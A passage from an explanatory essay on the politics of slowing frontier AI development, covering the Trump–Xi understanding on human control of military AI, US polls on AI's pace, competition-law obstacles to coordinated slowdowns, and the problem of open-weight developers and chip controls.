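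Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

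Amodei had ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. The Shenzhen understanding is about one use, so it belongs at the easy end. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

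Amodei argues for the speed limit on the grounds that each side would give up little by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and both would be safer. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side able to deter the other. Inspectors could verify those treaties by counting missiles, but they have no way yet to count AI research jobs from outside a data centre.

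### What the public wants

American voters are more cautious about AI than their government is. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. The Los Angeles Times reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

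Earlier polls gave similar figures, though the wording had some effect. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent answered "too quickly" and 2 percent "too slowly". Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in early May, and 71 percent said AI was advancing too quickly.

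Those questions didn't mention the possible drawbacks of a slowdown, but two other polls raised competition with China. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose the careful approach (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, margin of error 3 points). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, which found that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too or the American lead is large enough.

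Party loyalty may influence opinion on AI more than it did. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, after Trump had dismissed the warnings, about half of Republicans did, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. Some of the drop among Republicans could be due to the different pollsters and questions.

None of these polls included a question about pausing one kind of AI research, and few respondents are likely to have a settled view on such a pause. The polls are decent evidence that an American politician could support a limited slowdown without losing most voters, but much weaker evidence that voters would keep supporting it if Chinese models pulled ahead.

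### Competition law and commercial motives

Companies that want to slow down together may not be allowed to, because competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly risk breaking competition law, which exists partly to prevent such collusion. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, named this as an obstacle when she signed the July statement. Amodei thinks some of the most useful forms of coordination will need government support for legal reasons. Altman replied that companies don't need an exemption to start working on safety, which is true of embedded evaluators and shared standards but probably not of an agreement to slow down. A law would solve the problem, since companies that obey the same law are not colluding, but it would need the support of a government that is against slowing down.

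The Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, is also suspicious of the companies' reasons. According to AI Central, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described their safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors with compliance costs. AI Central makes the same case about the White House accord because frontier companies already have safety teams and outside evaluators, so if Congress turned the accord into law, the cost would fall on smaller developers. This is a good objection to licences and audits for everyone, but a weaker one to a pause on automated research above a large compute threshold, which would bind only the market leaders. Such a pause would still protect their position if it stopped the next company from catching up.

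Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them, while Sacks thought the AI companies wanted the rules to keep out newcomers. Others suspected that the calls for rules were marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Alberto, a newsletter writer, mentions that theory but thinks Amodei is mostly honest, noting that he was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it.

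A promise to slow down can still be useful if the motive is selfish. Sacks also pointed out that AI companies could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability works like the penalty in the table, and a company that slows down for fear of lawsuits may be more reliable than one that does so out of conviction. The motive matters more if the company also writes the rule.

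### Developers outside an agreement

Four days before the employees' statement appeared, 235 companies signed a letter organised by Microsoft in defence of open-weight models. Nvidia and Amazon signed, and OpenAI joined later. According to Willison's summary, the signatories argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that open models let many researchers find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did not sign, and said it had never called for a ban on open weights.

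The letter was not about pausing, and OpenAI saw no difficulty in supporting both statements. But the developers of open models are the hardest to include in an agreement. Some are in China, many are small, and none can take back a model once people have downloaded it. If they continue while the signatories stop, the lead that lets the signatories stop without falling behind shrinks every month.

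The number of possible defectors depends on what the pause covers. Developers with modest resources can improve a model's hacking skills or refine an image detector, so many could defect from a pause in either area. Running thousands of AI systems as researchers takes a very large number of chips, which few outsiders have. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could keep up the present race without "giant piles of chips" and the energy to run them, according to the record at openparliament.ca.

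The United States already uses chips in this way. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that the US government was limiting Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries. These controls would make an outsider take longer to catch up with a paused leader. But the Chinese government objected to such controls in Amodei's plan, so using them against China makes it less likely to join.
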